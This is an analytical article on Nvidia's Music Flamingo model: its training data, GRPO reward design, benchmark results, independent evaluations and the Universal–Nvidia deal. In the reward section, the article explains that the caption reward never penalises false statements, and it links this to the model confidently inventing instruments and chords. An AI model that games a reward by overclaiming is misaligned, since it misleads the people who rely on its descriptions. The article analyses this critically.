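MF-Skills also made up only slightly more than half of the examples in the main training round. The training program used its 3 million examples twice and about 5.2 million examples from older music datasets once. The older material includes the kind of short clips that Ghosh and colleagues criticise. Music4All contributed clips of about 30 seconds, and NSynth, a collection of single notes, contributed sounds of about four seconds.

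The project page and the paper also give different accounts of who wrote the captions. On the project page, Ghosh and colleagues credit "expert annotators" with the long captions and the questions. In the paper, they say that they prompted a language model to write both, and they print the prompts. The number of captions supports the paper's account, because a person who wrote one 452-word caption every half hour, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 525 years to write all 2.1 million. So do the terms on the model card, which place parts of the dataset generation under the licences of OpenAI and Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. Experts may well have checked some of the results, since the project page mentions spot checks, but there is no figure for how many captions they read.

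### MF-Think: written reasoning steps

A model trained on MF-Skills goes straight to its answer. Ghosh and colleagues wanted it to work through the evidence first, as a musician might establish the tempo and key before describing how a song's harmony supports its words, so they made MF-Think, a dataset in which a passage of reasoning comes before each answer. The paper's introduction gives its size as 300,000 examples, but the detailed description gives about 176,000 (117,000 questions and 59,000 captions), which matches the list of training data. The smaller figure is more likely to be correct.

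Ghosh and colleagues selected difficult examples from MF-Skills and had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, write the reasoning. They told it to write at most 250 words, as if it were listening to the track. They supplied the tempo, key, chords and lyrics to help it avoid mistakes, but told it not to mention them. They say that they gave gpt-oss-120b the audio when choosing the difficult examples. That can't be right, because the model accepts only text. Either another model made the selection or gpt-oss-120b used only the text.

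A model that couldn't hear the music thus wrote MF-Think's reasoning as if it had listened. An example based on a song by the Korean group Red Velvet shows the risk. The caption gives the key as B♭ major and lists a "iv (Eb)" chord. By convention, lowercase Roman numerals mean minor chords and capitals mean major ones, so E♭ major in this key should be IV. The reasoning passage then describes "a brief minor iv inflection" that gives the bridge a bittersweet colour. This detail may come from metadata that the paper doesn't include, or from a notation error that the next model presented as something heard in the song.

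To remove bad reasoning, Ghosh and colleagues split each passage into small steps. They then used the version of Music Flamingo that had just finished the main training round to check each step against the recording and answer yes or no. They rewrote passages with minor errors and discarded those with more than 30% of steps wrong.

This check is better than none because it brings the recording back into the process. But Music Flamingo, which does the checking, was trained on the same labels that the passages were based on. If essentia systematically mistakes one key for another, the captions repeat the mistake, Music Flamingo is trained on it, and gpt-oss-120b bases its reasoning on it. Music Flamingo is then likely to accept that reasoning. The method should be more reliable at catching gpt-oss-120b's careless inventions than errors the two models share.

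One finished example is a question about which chord comes just before the first chorus, at around 1:30, of "Gidenler Dönmez", by the Turkish singer Emel Sayın. The options are G minor, D, C minor, F, B♭ and E♭, and the answer is D. According to the reasoning in the example, the harmony tightens and the bass settles on D, which leads back to G minor, the song's home chord. This is sound theory, but it is so conventional that a music student could choose D without hearing the song. A correct answer would therefore be weak evidence that the model had listened.

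In the training round with MF-Think, Ghosh and colleagues added an instruction to each question to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. This round taught the model to reason and to use this layout, which the scoring program in the next stage relies on.

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

In the earlier stages, the model learned to reproduce the exact words supplied in each training example. In the last stage, it wrote its own answers, and Ghosh and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same question against each other and makes the better ones more likely. For each question q, the model wrote a group of G = 5 answers, o₁ to o_G, and a program gave each a reward, r₁ to r_G.

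An answer's reward matters only in comparison with the rest of its group. GRPO converts each reward into an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model answers the question about "Gidenler Dönmez" five times. Two answers follow the required layout and name the right chord, so they get 2 points each. Two follow the layout but name the wrong chord, so they get 1 point each. The last does neither and gets 0.

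The mean is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 1.2. The squared differences from the mean are 0.64, 0.64, 0.04, 0.04 and 1.44, and their average is 0.56, so the standard deviation is about 0.75. The advantages follow:

| Reward | Advantage, using the mean | Advantage, using the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.27 | −1.34 |
| 1 | −0.27 | −1.34 |
| 0 | −1.60 | −2.67 |

The last column is there because the formula in the paper subtracts the maximum reward instead of the mean. No answer could then have a positive advantage, so training would discourage every answer except the best ones and never directly encourage those. According to the paper's text, GRPO uses the average reward, as the standard method does, so the formula is probably a misprint. Confirming that would require checking whether the code also subtracts the maximum.

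The five advantages then enter the objective, the quantity that training tries to increase:

J(θ) = average over questions of { (1/G) Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ] }

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π_θ for the model with those weights. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of answer oᵢ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. If training has made an answer 30% more likely, ρᵢ is 1.3.

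Training pushes up the product ρᵢAᵢ, which grows when a good answer becomes more likely or a bad one less likely. The *clip* function limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, it holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Without the limit, an answer with an advantage of 1.07 and a ratio of 1.3 would contribute 1.39. The objective uses the smaller, clipped value, 1.2 × 1.07 = 1.28, so making that answer even more likely doesn't increase the objective further.

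The final term, D_KL, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that change. Without such a penalty, a model can start producing strange text that happens to score well. In standard GRPO, the reference is the model before this stage began.

If all five answers earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the question about which answer is better. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong are therefore useless here. This is another reason to make the multiple-choice questions harder to guess.

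### What earns a reward

Ghosh and colleagues used three rewards. All of them are simple rules that a program can apply without human help.

The *format reward* is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are between the right markers and 0 otherwise. It applies to every example.

For questions, the model also receives an *accuracy reward* if its final answer exactly matches the correct one. The program first cleans up both texts, presumably to remove differences such as capitalization.

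A caption of several hundred words can't be graded by exact match, so Ghosh and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b convert the correct caption into a structured record. Their example describes an Americana song at 125 BPM in G minor, with 4/4 time. The record has 11 categories, which also include the song's sections, instruments, voice, lyrical themes and notes on the mix. The program searches the model's caption for the words in the record. The score, which the researchers call the *structured thinking reward*, is the number of matches divided by the number of categories. If the caption matches one word in each of 8 categories, it scores 8/11, or about 0.73.

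Despite its name, the structured thinking reward scores only the caption. The paper's formulas include no check on whether the reasoning is true, so a model that misidentifies the key in its reasoning but picks the correct option still gets the full reward. On the project page, Ghosh and colleagues say the rewards favour "theory-correct explanations" and faithful references to the lyrics, which goes well beyond the rules in the paper.

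The caption reward is also crude. If a song's record lists 125 BPM, a caption with 124 BPM earns no more for tempo than one with 60. The reward measures agreement with the record, which comes from an MF-Skills caption and so contains any errors the labelling tools made. If the record lists 130.43 BPM for a 128 BPM song, the model has to reproduce the wrong number to earn the point.

More seriously, the reward counts matches and doesn't penalize false statements. The record for the Americana song lists an acoustic guitar, a banjo and a mandolin. A caption that names only those three gets the same score as one that adds a fiddle, a harmonica and a pedal steel guitar, even if the added instruments aren't on the recording. When the model is unsure, naming more instruments can raise its score and never lowers it. The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits false additions only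 indirectly, because it applies to true ones as well.

One would expect this kind of training to make a model say too much, and expert listeners did find that Music Flamingo sometimes describes chords and percussion that aren't there. The reward may not be the main cause, because the model had already learned from millions of captions that describe every aspect of a song with complete confidence, however weak the evidence. Nvidia would have to compare the rate of invented details before and after reinforcement learning to separate the two causes, but the paper reports only that two question-answering scores were lower without this stage. An obvious experiment would be to deduct points in the reward for unsupported instruments or chords, though this would need more complete records than the present ones.

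The University of Maryland describes this stage differently. According to its article, human musicians worked with the model after its training to reinforce its musical reasoning. The paper describes no such work. Musicians did compare Music Flamingo's captions with those of other models, and the university may have mistaken that evaluation for training.

### Hardware and time

Ghosh and colleagues trained the model on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. They spread the model's weights across the chips because long songs and captions need so much memory. They lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, from 0.000015 in the main round to 0.00001 with MF-Think and 0.000001 during reinforcement learning. Small adjustments are a sensible precaution in that last stage, when the model is learning from its own answers and a flawed reward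 could quickly undo earlier training.

The paper doesn't say how long this took. The University of Maryland says it took a month, or about 92,000 chip-hours if the 128 chips ran continuously, but doesn't say whether that month includes the preliminary work on Audio Flamingo 3. The university also wrongly calls the chips Nvidia's most powerful. The A100 dates from 2020, and Ghosh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo Next on 128 H100s, the A100's successor.

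## How well Music Flamingo understands music: the tests since November 2025

When Ghosh and colleagues released Music Flamingo in November 2025, they claimed state-of-the-art results on 12 music benchmarks. Their abstract at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, makes a similar claim. The claim is relative to the rivals of that time, mainly GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Omni, which are now old. Outside researchers have since tested the model on new questions, and it did much worse.

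### The scores in the paper

Scores are percentages of correct answers unless the table gives another measure.

| Test | What it asks | Music Flamingo | Earlier model listed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuChoMusic | multiple-choice questions about short clips | 74.58 | 52.10 (Qwen3-Omni) |
| MMAU, music part | music questions from a broad audio test | 76.83 | 73.95 (Audio Flamingo 3) |
| MMAU-Pro, music part | harder questions, written by experts | 65.60 | 64.90 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
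| MMAR, music part | questions that need several steps of reasoning | 48.66 | 46.12 (Qwen2.5-Omni) |
| Music AVQA | questions about filmed performances, using only the sound | 73.6 | 76.7 (Audio Flamingo 3) |
| Medley-Solos-DB | which instrument is playing a solo | 90.86 | 85.80 (Audio Flamingo 2) |
| NSynth | which instrument plays a single note | 80.76 | 78.9 (Audio Flamingo 3) |
| GTZAN | the genre of a clip | 84.45 | 80.00 (Pengi) |
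| MusicCaps | a caption, which GPT-5 grades | 8.8 | 7.2 (Qwen3-Omni) |
| Opencpop | Chinese lyrics (word error rate, lower is better) | 12.9 | 53.7 (GPT-4o) |
| MUSDB18 | English lyrics (word error rate, lower is better) | 19.6 | 32.7 (GPT-4o) |

The lyrics results are the most impressive. A word error rate of 12.9% means about one wrong, missing or added word in every eight, while GPT-4o made more than one such error in every two words. The model may do better in Chinese than in English because the Chinese test uses Opencpop, a corpus for training synthetic singers, whose vocals are cleaner than those on a finished record. The model may also have trained on songs in the English test. Its training data included recordings from the MUSDB collection, and Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether they held back the test songs.

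Most of the leads on question-answering tests are small. *HumMusQA* (Weck, Puentes and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,618 music questions in MMAU-Pro, so Music Flamingo's lead of 0.7 points there is about 11 answers and could easily be luck. That lead also depends on reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. Without it, Music Flamingo scored 63.9%, a point below Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MuChoMusic, it scored 69.5% without reinforcement learning, still far ahead of Qwen3-Omni.

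Music AVQA is the only test in the paper that Music Flamingo lost, even though its training data included examples from that dataset. Ghosh and colleagues don't explain the result. Audio Flamingo 3 trained on the same examples, so the later specialisation in full songs may have weakened some of the model's earlier skill.

Three of Music Flamingo's developers, Ghosh, Duraiswami and Manocha, also co-wrote MMAU and MMAU-Pro, and several of the benchmarks in the table influenced the model's training questions. Music Flamingo was also trained on NSynth and MusicCaps data, which a general model such as GPT-4o may not have been. Such overlap is not unusual in a small field, but it makes the outside tests more important.

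Ghosh and colleagues also don't make clear how they chose rival models. They write that their main table compares only open models, but it includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For MuChoMusic, the only rival they list is Qwen3-Omni, so a reader can't tell whether they also tested Gemini on it.

### How a model can answer without listening

The 22-point lead on MuChoMusic is the largest on any of the question-answering tests, but it needs a closer look because researchers had already found a serious flaw in the original benchmark.

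*MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,187 questions about 644 tracks. Gemini 1.0 Pro generated the questions from human-written descriptions, and 222 paid participants helped check the questions against the recordings. One of the six authors, Elio Quinton, worked at Universal Music Group, so UMG was involved in the benchmark more than a year before its agreement with Nvidia. Qwen-Audio, the best of the five models tested, answered 51.4% correctly, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers already suspected that the models relied too much on the text.

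In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) then gave the questions to 11 language models that can't take in sound. Eight scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%, higher than Qwen-Audio. OpenMU, an audio model, did worse than the text-only model it was built on.

One question asks which instrument begins the piece, and the options are a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. The text-only Llama 3.1 70B first eliminated "rueful tune", which isn't an instrument. It then correctly chose the guitar, reasoning that an acoustic guitar often opens folk, rock and pop songs. "Rueful tune" may also have been a clue, because each MuChoMusic question includes an option that is true of the track but doesn't answer the question, and a rueful song is more likely to start with an acoustic guitar than with a synthesizer.

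Zang and colleagues kept the questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong options. They measured how much a question depends on hearing with a *perceptual index*:

PI = probability that a text-only model gives to the wrong options / probability it gives to all the options

Suppose a text-only model gives the correct answer, "acoustic guitar", a probability of 0.55 and the three wrong options a combined 0.45, so the index is 0.45. If "electric guitar" and "piano" replace the weaker wrong options and the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.15, the index rises to 0.85. Zang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to write many plausible wrong answers and Qwen2.5-7B to find the most tempting ones. The average index rose from 0.427 to 0.861, and the accuracy of text-only models fell to about chance.

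Ghosh and colleagues used this harder version, so the score of 74.58% is better evidence of listening than it would be on the original. Music Flamingo's own language model is Qwen2.5-7B, so the wrong options are ones it would be especially likely to choose if it ignored the music.

Music Flamingo's familiarity with MusicCaps may still account for part of its lead. Of MuChoMusic's 1,187 questions, 858 come from MusicCaps descriptions. Music Flamingo trained on about half of MusicCaps, and MuChoMusic uses the part set aside for testing, so the model probably hadn't learned the answers. But it had learned how the descriptions are worded and what they tend to mention. Ghosh and colleagues report no control with noise or silence in place of the music, which would have shown how well the model could guess the answers without hearing it.

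### SongCaps, the developers' own caption test

Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of the long captions that are Music Flamingo's speciality. Ghosh and colleagues built SongCaps, a set of 1,000 songs from many cultures, to test these captions. People rated each model's captions from 1 to 10, and GPT-5 scored their coverage (how much they include) and correctness. The average human rating was 8.3 for Music Flamingo and 6.5 for Audio Flamingo 3.

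Music Flamingo's correctness score has two published values, 8.9 and 8.0. The table in the paper lists 8.9, with 6.8 for Audio Flamingo 3, but the paper's text gives 8.0. On the project page, Ghosh and colleagues list 8.0 for Music Flamingo and 6.2 for Audio Flamingo 3. They use 6.2 again in their later paper on Audio Flamingo Next, so 8.0 is probably the right figure for Music Flamingo. With either pair, Music Flamingo scores about two points higher than the older model. Audio Flamingo Next scores 8.9 for correctness, so it is clearly better than Music Flamingo if 8.0 is right, and level with it if 8.9 is right.

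Coverage favours longer captions. Audio Flamingo 3 usually writes a few sentences, so a model that writes several hundred words about every aspect of a song will almost inevitably cover more. The human ratings are more persuasive, though the paper doesn't say how many raters there were or how much they agreed. Audio Flamingo 3 is the only rival whose SongCaps scores the paper reports, and it wasn't meant to write captions of this kind.

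### What musicians found in twelve songs

Ghosh and colleagues also asked trained musicians to compare Music Flamingo's descriptions with those of Qwen3-Omni, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first comparison used eight songs, four in English and four in Brazilian Portuguese, half by very popular artists and half by less familiar ones. The second used five songs in five languages. The two comparisons covered only 12 songs in total, because "Ai Se Eu Te Pego" was in both.

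In the first comparison, Music Flamingo gave a tempo and a key most consistently. When it got a key wrong, it usually confused relative major and minor. It did poorly on Brazilian genres, and it sometimes named the wrong chords or misdescribed a song's structure. Gemini was best at genre overall but made strange mistakes, such as describing ABBA's "Money, Money, Money" as a ska cover. GPT-4o gave more detail when it recognised a famous song, perhaps drawn from text in its training data.

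The second comparison has more detail on tempo and key:

| Song | Music Flamingo | What the comparison gives as correct | Errors by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enamorados" (Niuver) | 107 BPM, A minor | A minor, although the metadata list C major | none given |
| "Jim & Pam" (Annika Wells) | 157.9 BPM, D major | a felt pulse of about 79 BPM, D major | Gemini: 120–125 BPM, E |
| "La fille" (Louane) | 130.43 BPM, C major | about 128 BPM, C major | Gemini and GPT-4o: too slow or in the wrong key |
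| "Ai Se Eu Te Pego" (Michel Teló) | 93.75 BPM, B major | about 96 BPM | claims of 128–140 BPM |
| "Trava u doma" (Zemlyane) | 130.43 BPM, A minor | about 130 BPM, A minor | GPT-4o: about 100–110 BPM |

Music Flamingo made no serious tempo error on these five songs, since counting "Jim & Pam" at double speed is defensible. Its main fault was giving too much detail. It reported a drum machine and a synth bass in "Jim & Pam", which has an acoustic arrangement with claps and finger snaps. In "La fille", a piano song with very light drums, it reported a brushed drum kit and some colourful chords that aren't in published charts.

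Qwen3-Omni made a more basic mistake by calling two of the five songs instrumentals, though both have vocals. Music Flamingo did not make this mistake, and the musicians generally found its descriptions of mood and lyrics accurate but lacking in cultural background.

Music Flamingo's description of "Ai Se Eu Te Pego" shows how a wrong genre can affect the rest of a description. The song is *sertanejo universitário*, a modern pop style with roots in Brazilian country music. Music Flamingo calls it forró, a dance music from the north-east of Brazil with a prominent accordion. The mistake is understandable because the song also has an accordion. But once "Forró" is in the first sentence, words that often occur with forró become more likely in later sentences.

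According to Ghosh and colleagues, the wrong genre led to mentions of percussion typical of forró. The only percussion in the caption they print is an ordinary kick drum, snare and hi-hats, so they may have had another output in mind. But the wrong genre does affect what the printed caption says about the song's background. It describes a "traditional dance-hall style" and places the song in a revival of traditional forró that would appeal to fans of classic regional music. The tempo is about right and the song does have an accordion, but the caption would give a reader the wrong idea of a global pop hit.

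The caption for "Trava u doma" has a similar problem. Music Flamingo labels this Soviet pop-rock song progressive rock, places it in the modern Russian tradition and connects it with a revival in the 2000s. The musicians consider the genre label nearly right and easy to correct. That seems too lenient, because correcting the label would leave the wrong era in the caption.

Twelve songs are enough to identify kinds of error but not to measure how often they occur. The developers also chose the songs, and some standards are loose, such as whether a chord appears in "public charts". The criticism of Music Flamingo is more convincing than the overall ranking that puts it first, because the developers had no reason to exaggerate its faults.

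### The encoder hears genre better than key

Some of the model's weaknesses may come from its encoder, AF-Whisper. A comparison of encoders led Ghosh and colleagues to add exercises on keys and chords. In that comparison, they averaged all of an encoder's vectors for a recording and trained a single simple layer to predict the key or genre from the average. Such a small layer can't do much analysis, so its accuracy shows how easily the information can be read from the vectors.

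| Encoder | Key | Genre |
|---|---|---|
| AF-Whisper | 40.56% | 91.37% |
| Qwen2-Audio's encoder | 34.10% | 89.99% |
| MERT | 56.12% | 78.96% |

Random guessing among the 12 major and 12 minor keys would be right about 4% of the time, so AF-Whisper does retain some information about key. Ghosh and colleagues plan to try an encoder that preserves more of this kind of detail.

Differences between the tests may explain why musicians still praised the keys Music Flamingo named. Averaging the vectors discards the order of the notes, which the full model can use. The full model also had a great deal of further training with key labels. The key test uses electronic dance music, whereas most of the 12 songs are pop or rock with clear chords. Some of those songs are famous, so the language model may have learned their keys from text.

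In genre classification on GTZAN, a single layer trained on top of AF-Whisper reaches 91.37%, while the full Music Flamingo model scores 84.45%. The layer had the advantage of training on GTZAN's own labels, and the two tests may not use the same clips. Still, AF-Whisper's vectors seem to contain more information about genre than Music Flamingo's answers reflect.

### Independent tests of Music Flamingo

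Benno Weck, Dmitry Bogdanov and colleagues published *HumMusQA*, one of the first outside tests, in March 2026. It covers similar subjects to MuChoMusic, which Weck and Bogdanov had also worked on, but this time three music theory experts wrote all 320 questions by hand and answered each other's questions without seeing the intended answers. They used excerpts of 30 to 90 seconds from 108 openly licensed tracks. A typical hard question is which intervals create the dissonance in a background guitar.

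Music Flamingo answered 58.5% of the 320 questions correctly. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 58.1%, so training on millions of new captions and questions had made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-Omni, an older general model of about the same size, came first with 64.3%. A gap of six points isn't conclusive with so few questions, but the test doesn't show the large lead that Music Flamingo was supposed to have over such models.

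The three models did not differ much in how far the music helped them. Weck and colleagues repeated the test with silence in place of the recordings:

| Model | With the music | With silence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.3% | 47.0% | 17.3 points |
| Music Flamingo | 58.5% | 42.2% | 16.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.9% | 39.8% | 16.1 points |

Most of Qwen2.5-Omni's lead over Music Flamingo remains when the audio is silent, so the lead comes largely from better guessing. Music Flamingo does just as well with noise (42.9%) as with silence. Even people who write questions carefully evidently leave clues in them. For example, one question mentioned a "very popular" synthesizer sound, and a text-only model could pick "supersaw" because the other three options were basic waveforms.

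Music Flamingo trailed Qwen2.5-Omni mainly on the easy questions, where it scored 60.9% against 73.9%. The two were level on the medium and hard questions. This pattern is consistent with Music Flamingo's training, which stressed theory, but the hard questions are weak evidence because Gemini 2.5 Flash answered half of them correctly from the text alone.

Music Flamingo's answers also often changed with the order of the options, although a listener who recognises a clarinet should choose "clarinet" wherever it appears in the list. Weck and colleagues asked each question four times with the options in a different order, and the model gave the same answer every time for only 39.1% of the questions, compared with 55.0% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 66.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

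The first public checkpoint lacked time embeddings, which might explain some of the gap between Nvidia's results and outsiders' results. Their absence should matter little, though, for excerpts of about a minute.

Music Flamingo does better when tested on its captions. *Jamendo-MT-QA* (2026) tests how well models compare two tracks. Music Flamingo described each track separately, and a language model answered from the two captions. The written comparisons based on Music Flamingo's captions were the best of any captioning model in the test, and were competitive with those from models that take in both recordings at once.

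Music Flamingo trailed general models on two other tasks. In *UniVerse* (2026), a test on musical cultures with little available data, it finished behind Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which led with 74.4%. This is consistent with the developers' warning that it has a limited understanding of underrepresented traditions. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) compares models' judgments of AI-generated music with expert ratings. Music Flamingo scored 0.21 for judging quality, below Qwen3-Omni at 0.31 and no better than Audio Flamingo 3 at 0.24.

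### Invented details in the base model

The most thorough study of invented details covers Audio Flamingo 3, not Music Flamingo. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models*, asked nine models to describe 440 MusicCaps clips, split the descriptions into separate claims and checked those for which they had evidence. Audio Flamingo 3 came first on all three of their overall measures, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Even so, the evidence contradicted many of its checkable claims:

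| Subject of the claim | Share contradicted |
|---|---|
| Vocals | 56.1% |
| Tempo | 54.1% |
| Instruments | 39.0% |
| Key | 34.8% |
| Genre | 15.0% |
| Mood | 6.6% |

Some of these contradictions are probably checking errors. The tempo program agreed with human experts on only 72.6% of the clips they reviewed, and the vocal program detects voice activity in general and can miss singing. Audio Flamingo 3 was right 80.7% of the time when Liu and colleagues asked it directly about vocals, so it invents more when it writes freely. This is a concern for Music Flamingo because its descriptions are far longer and contain more claims.

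Music Flamingo's extra training on tempo and key may well have reduced those errors, but the same test wouldn't confirm this for keys. Liu and colleagues check keys with essentia, the program that supplied the key labels for MF-Skills, so a high score could simply mean that the model had learned to label keys the way essentia does.

### How newer models compare

*PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent direct comparison. It takes 250 multiple-choice questions from piano lessons on YouTube, with passages of 2 to 20 seconds, and presents the same music in different forms. Models received the original piano audio, which software had separated from the teacher's voice, or a synthesised version. Some also received the pitch, loudness and timing of each note as text.

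| Model | No music | Synthesised piano | Recorded piano | Notes as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6% | 78.4% | 80.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 52.0% | 62.4% | 63.2% | 57.2% |
| Music Flamingo | not given | 45.6% | 42.4% | not given |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | not given | 38.8% | 37.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.8% | not given | not given | 93.2% |

Music Flamingo beat its base model by five to seven points, which suggests that the specialised training helped here. But other open models scored between 41.2% and 51.6% without any music, so Music Flamingo's results are about what a similar model could get from the questions alone. Bradshaw and colleagues couldn't test Music Flamingo itself this way because it didn't follow instructions reliably when it received only text.

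GPT-6 Astra's score of 93.2% suggests that the best models can usually reason correctly about music once they have the notes, and that their main difficulty is no longer reasoning but getting the notes from the sound. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that more training on captions and question-answer pairs, the method behind Music Flamingo, may not be enough. They suggest training on material that ties words to particular moments in the music, as a teacher's comments do.

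Solo piano is a hard test for Music Flamingo, whose developers list piano technique among its weak points. *PianoBench* also uses very short passages, and *HumMusQA* uses excerpts of at most 90 seconds, so neither tests whether the model can follow a whole song. Yet Music Flamingo routinely names individual chords in its captions, and a model that can do this reliably should do better on short piano passages.

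Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't lead on every musical task. In *RAIL* (2026), a broad hearing test, it led on rhythm, but Audio Flamingo 3 scored 74.51% on musical judgement, well above every proprietary model. Gemini 3.1 Pro also came first in *Music I Care About* (2026), a test on chorales, but scored only 59.0% across recordings, sheet music and symbolic notation. Recordings were the hardest of the three forms for the models on average.

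## January to December 2026: what Universal and Nvidia agreed, and what followed

UMG and Nvidia announced their partnership on 6 January 2026, before the less flattering outside tests of Music Flamingo appeared. UMG may have run private tests first, but in its press release it relies on Nvidia's results and credits the model with a "rich, human-like understanding of songs".

### The three parts of the plan

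Universal Music Group divides the plan into discovery, fan engagement and creation tools.

For discovery, the two companies "are extending" Music Flamingo so that listeners can search for music by more than genre and tag. UMG's example is finding songs by "emotional narrative and cultural resonance". Searching by emotional narrative looks more achievable, because Music Flamingo's captions are better on mood and lyrics than on cultural background. A search for a break-up song with a hopeful ending is therefore more likely to work than one for the songs people danced to in Recife in the 1990s. Both kinds of search would also need a system built around the model, because Music Flamingo describes recordings but doesn't rank them.

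Fan engagement overlaps a good deal with discovery. UMG promises "interactive experiences" beyond playlists and search but doesn't describe one. It expects new artists to have a better chance of reaching the listeners most likely to become devoted fans. It also wants artists to have tools to analyse, describe and share their own music. This is the most concrete of these ideas, since Music Flamingo can already write such descriptions. An artist without a publicist might find a first draft useful, provided that somebody checks it for errors, such as a mention of a drum machine that isn't on the recording.

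Nvidia and UMG "will establish" an artist incubator for creation tools, where artists, songwriters and producers help design AI tools and test them in their own work. Music Flamingo can't generate music, so any tool that does would need a different model, and UMG doesn't name one. The incubator might instead produce tools that only analyse music, such as one that comments on the structure of a demo.

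The companies also plan joint research, with "creative laboratories" advised by artists, songwriters, labels and publishers. Some of this work would use UMG's studios, including Abbey Road in London and Capitol in Los Angeles. UMG's own research group, the Music & Advanced Machine Learning Lab (MAML), had trained models on Nvidia's infrastructure before the partnership.

UMG will continue to use that infrastructure to develop "responsibly trained AI-driven business and creative processes", which could cover anything from royalty accounting to demo recordings. But this part of the plan may have the clearest commercial value for Nvidia, since AI development at UMG creates demand for Nvidia's chips.

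### Commitments and aims

UMG's wording varies in firmness, and some of its promises are much easier to check than others.

| Plan | UMG's wording | What would show that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extend Music Flamingo | "are extending" | a new version of the model, or a service that uses it |
| Set up an artist incubator | "will establish" | named members, or a first tool |
| Do research together | "will undertake" | joint papers, models or patents |
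| Use Nvidia's infrastructure at UMG | "will use" | UMG systems that run on it |
| Improve on current search and personalisation | "will explore" | no obvious test |
| Protect artists' work and ensure attribution | "will pursue new approaches" | a working method that outsiders could examine |

The first four are commitments, though none has a deadline. The last two are aims that the companies promised only to explore and pursue, so they could honour both without producing anything.

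Other passages use the present tense, as if a service already existed. UMG writes that Music Flamingo "enables listeners to explore music" in new ways and "powers richer discovery experiences". In January, anyone with suitable hardware could download the model and ask it about a song, but UMG named no service that let listeners explore its catalog this way.

### What UMG left out

The release contains no price and no indication of which company, if either, pays the other. It also has no launch date, named product or mention of exclusivity. UMG doesn't say who would own an extended Music Flamingo, or whether Nvidia would publish it as it published the original.

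UMG has since partly disclosed the length of the agreement. Sir Lucian Grainge, its chairman and chief executive, called it "a multi-year partnership" on an earnings call on 5 March, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026).

UMG also names no streaming service. It doesn't run a major one, so a company such as Spotify or Deezer would have to adopt the extended model, or UMG would have to offer it directly to fans. UMG does have about 1,600 online stores, but they sell records and merchandise, and few people use them to find something to listen to. When an analyst on the same March call asked about streaming services' rights to launch AI products, Michael Nash, UMG's chief digital officer, replied that he had seen products in development and found them "incredibly compelling". Music Business Worldwide doesn't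 report whether any of them used Music Flamingo.

The most important unstated detail is whether the agreement includes training Music Flamingo on UMG's recordings. Richard Kerris, who heads Nvidia's media business, comes closest to addressing this when he speaks of "extending NVIDIA's Music Flamingo with UMG's unmatched catalog and creative ecosystem". This could mean training the model on the recordings, or running the existing model on them and storing the descriptions it generates. UMG's statement about "leveraging" the catalog is no clearer.

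### How the press described the deal

Some accounts filled in these gaps. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia and UMG team up on 'ethical AI' for music* (2026) describes a plan to train Music Flamingo on UMG's library of "more than 3 million tracks". The release mentions neither the training nor the number. The number fits the known size of UMG's catalog, and the training is a reasonable guess from Kerris's remark, but TechCentral.ie presents the training as settled. A reader could easily conclude that UMG had agreed to hand over its entire catalog as training data.

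SoundGuys calls the partnership a "joint venture", which usually means a business that two companies own together, but UMG announced a collaboration and no new company. SoundGuys also suggests that combining UMG's library with Nvidia's Audio Flamingo architecture would "enhance originality". In the release, that phrase describes the incubator, so SoundGuys mixes up the listening model with the creation tools.

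The University of Maryland's GAMMA research group describes Music Flamingo as "being adopted" by UMG. That wording suggests a finished tool in regular use, but UMG announced a development project.

Bloomberg's *Universal Partners With Nvidia on AI Music Creation, Discovery* (2026) reports that Universal called the collaboration the first of its kind. The release uses "ground-breaking" instead, so Bloomberg may have got the phrase directly from Universal. The phrase means little, because Universal also described its agreement with the voice-AI company ElevenLabs as "first-of-its-kind" eight months later.

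### Why the two companies wanted it

Grainge presents the deal as the leading technology company and the leading music company joining to serve artists. He describes Nvidia's "commitment to responsible AI principles" as "critically important". That emphasis makes sense for Universal, which had recently been suing AI developers. If the world's most valuable company accepts that AI firms should respect copyright, smaller firms will find it harder to argue that they can't afford to.

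Grainge also had investors to convince. On the March call, he complained that many of them look at AI and media and see "only risk", and said that UMG fundamentally disagreed. He expects AI to bring new formats and extra revenue. A partnership with Nvidia helps him make that case, even before it produces anything.

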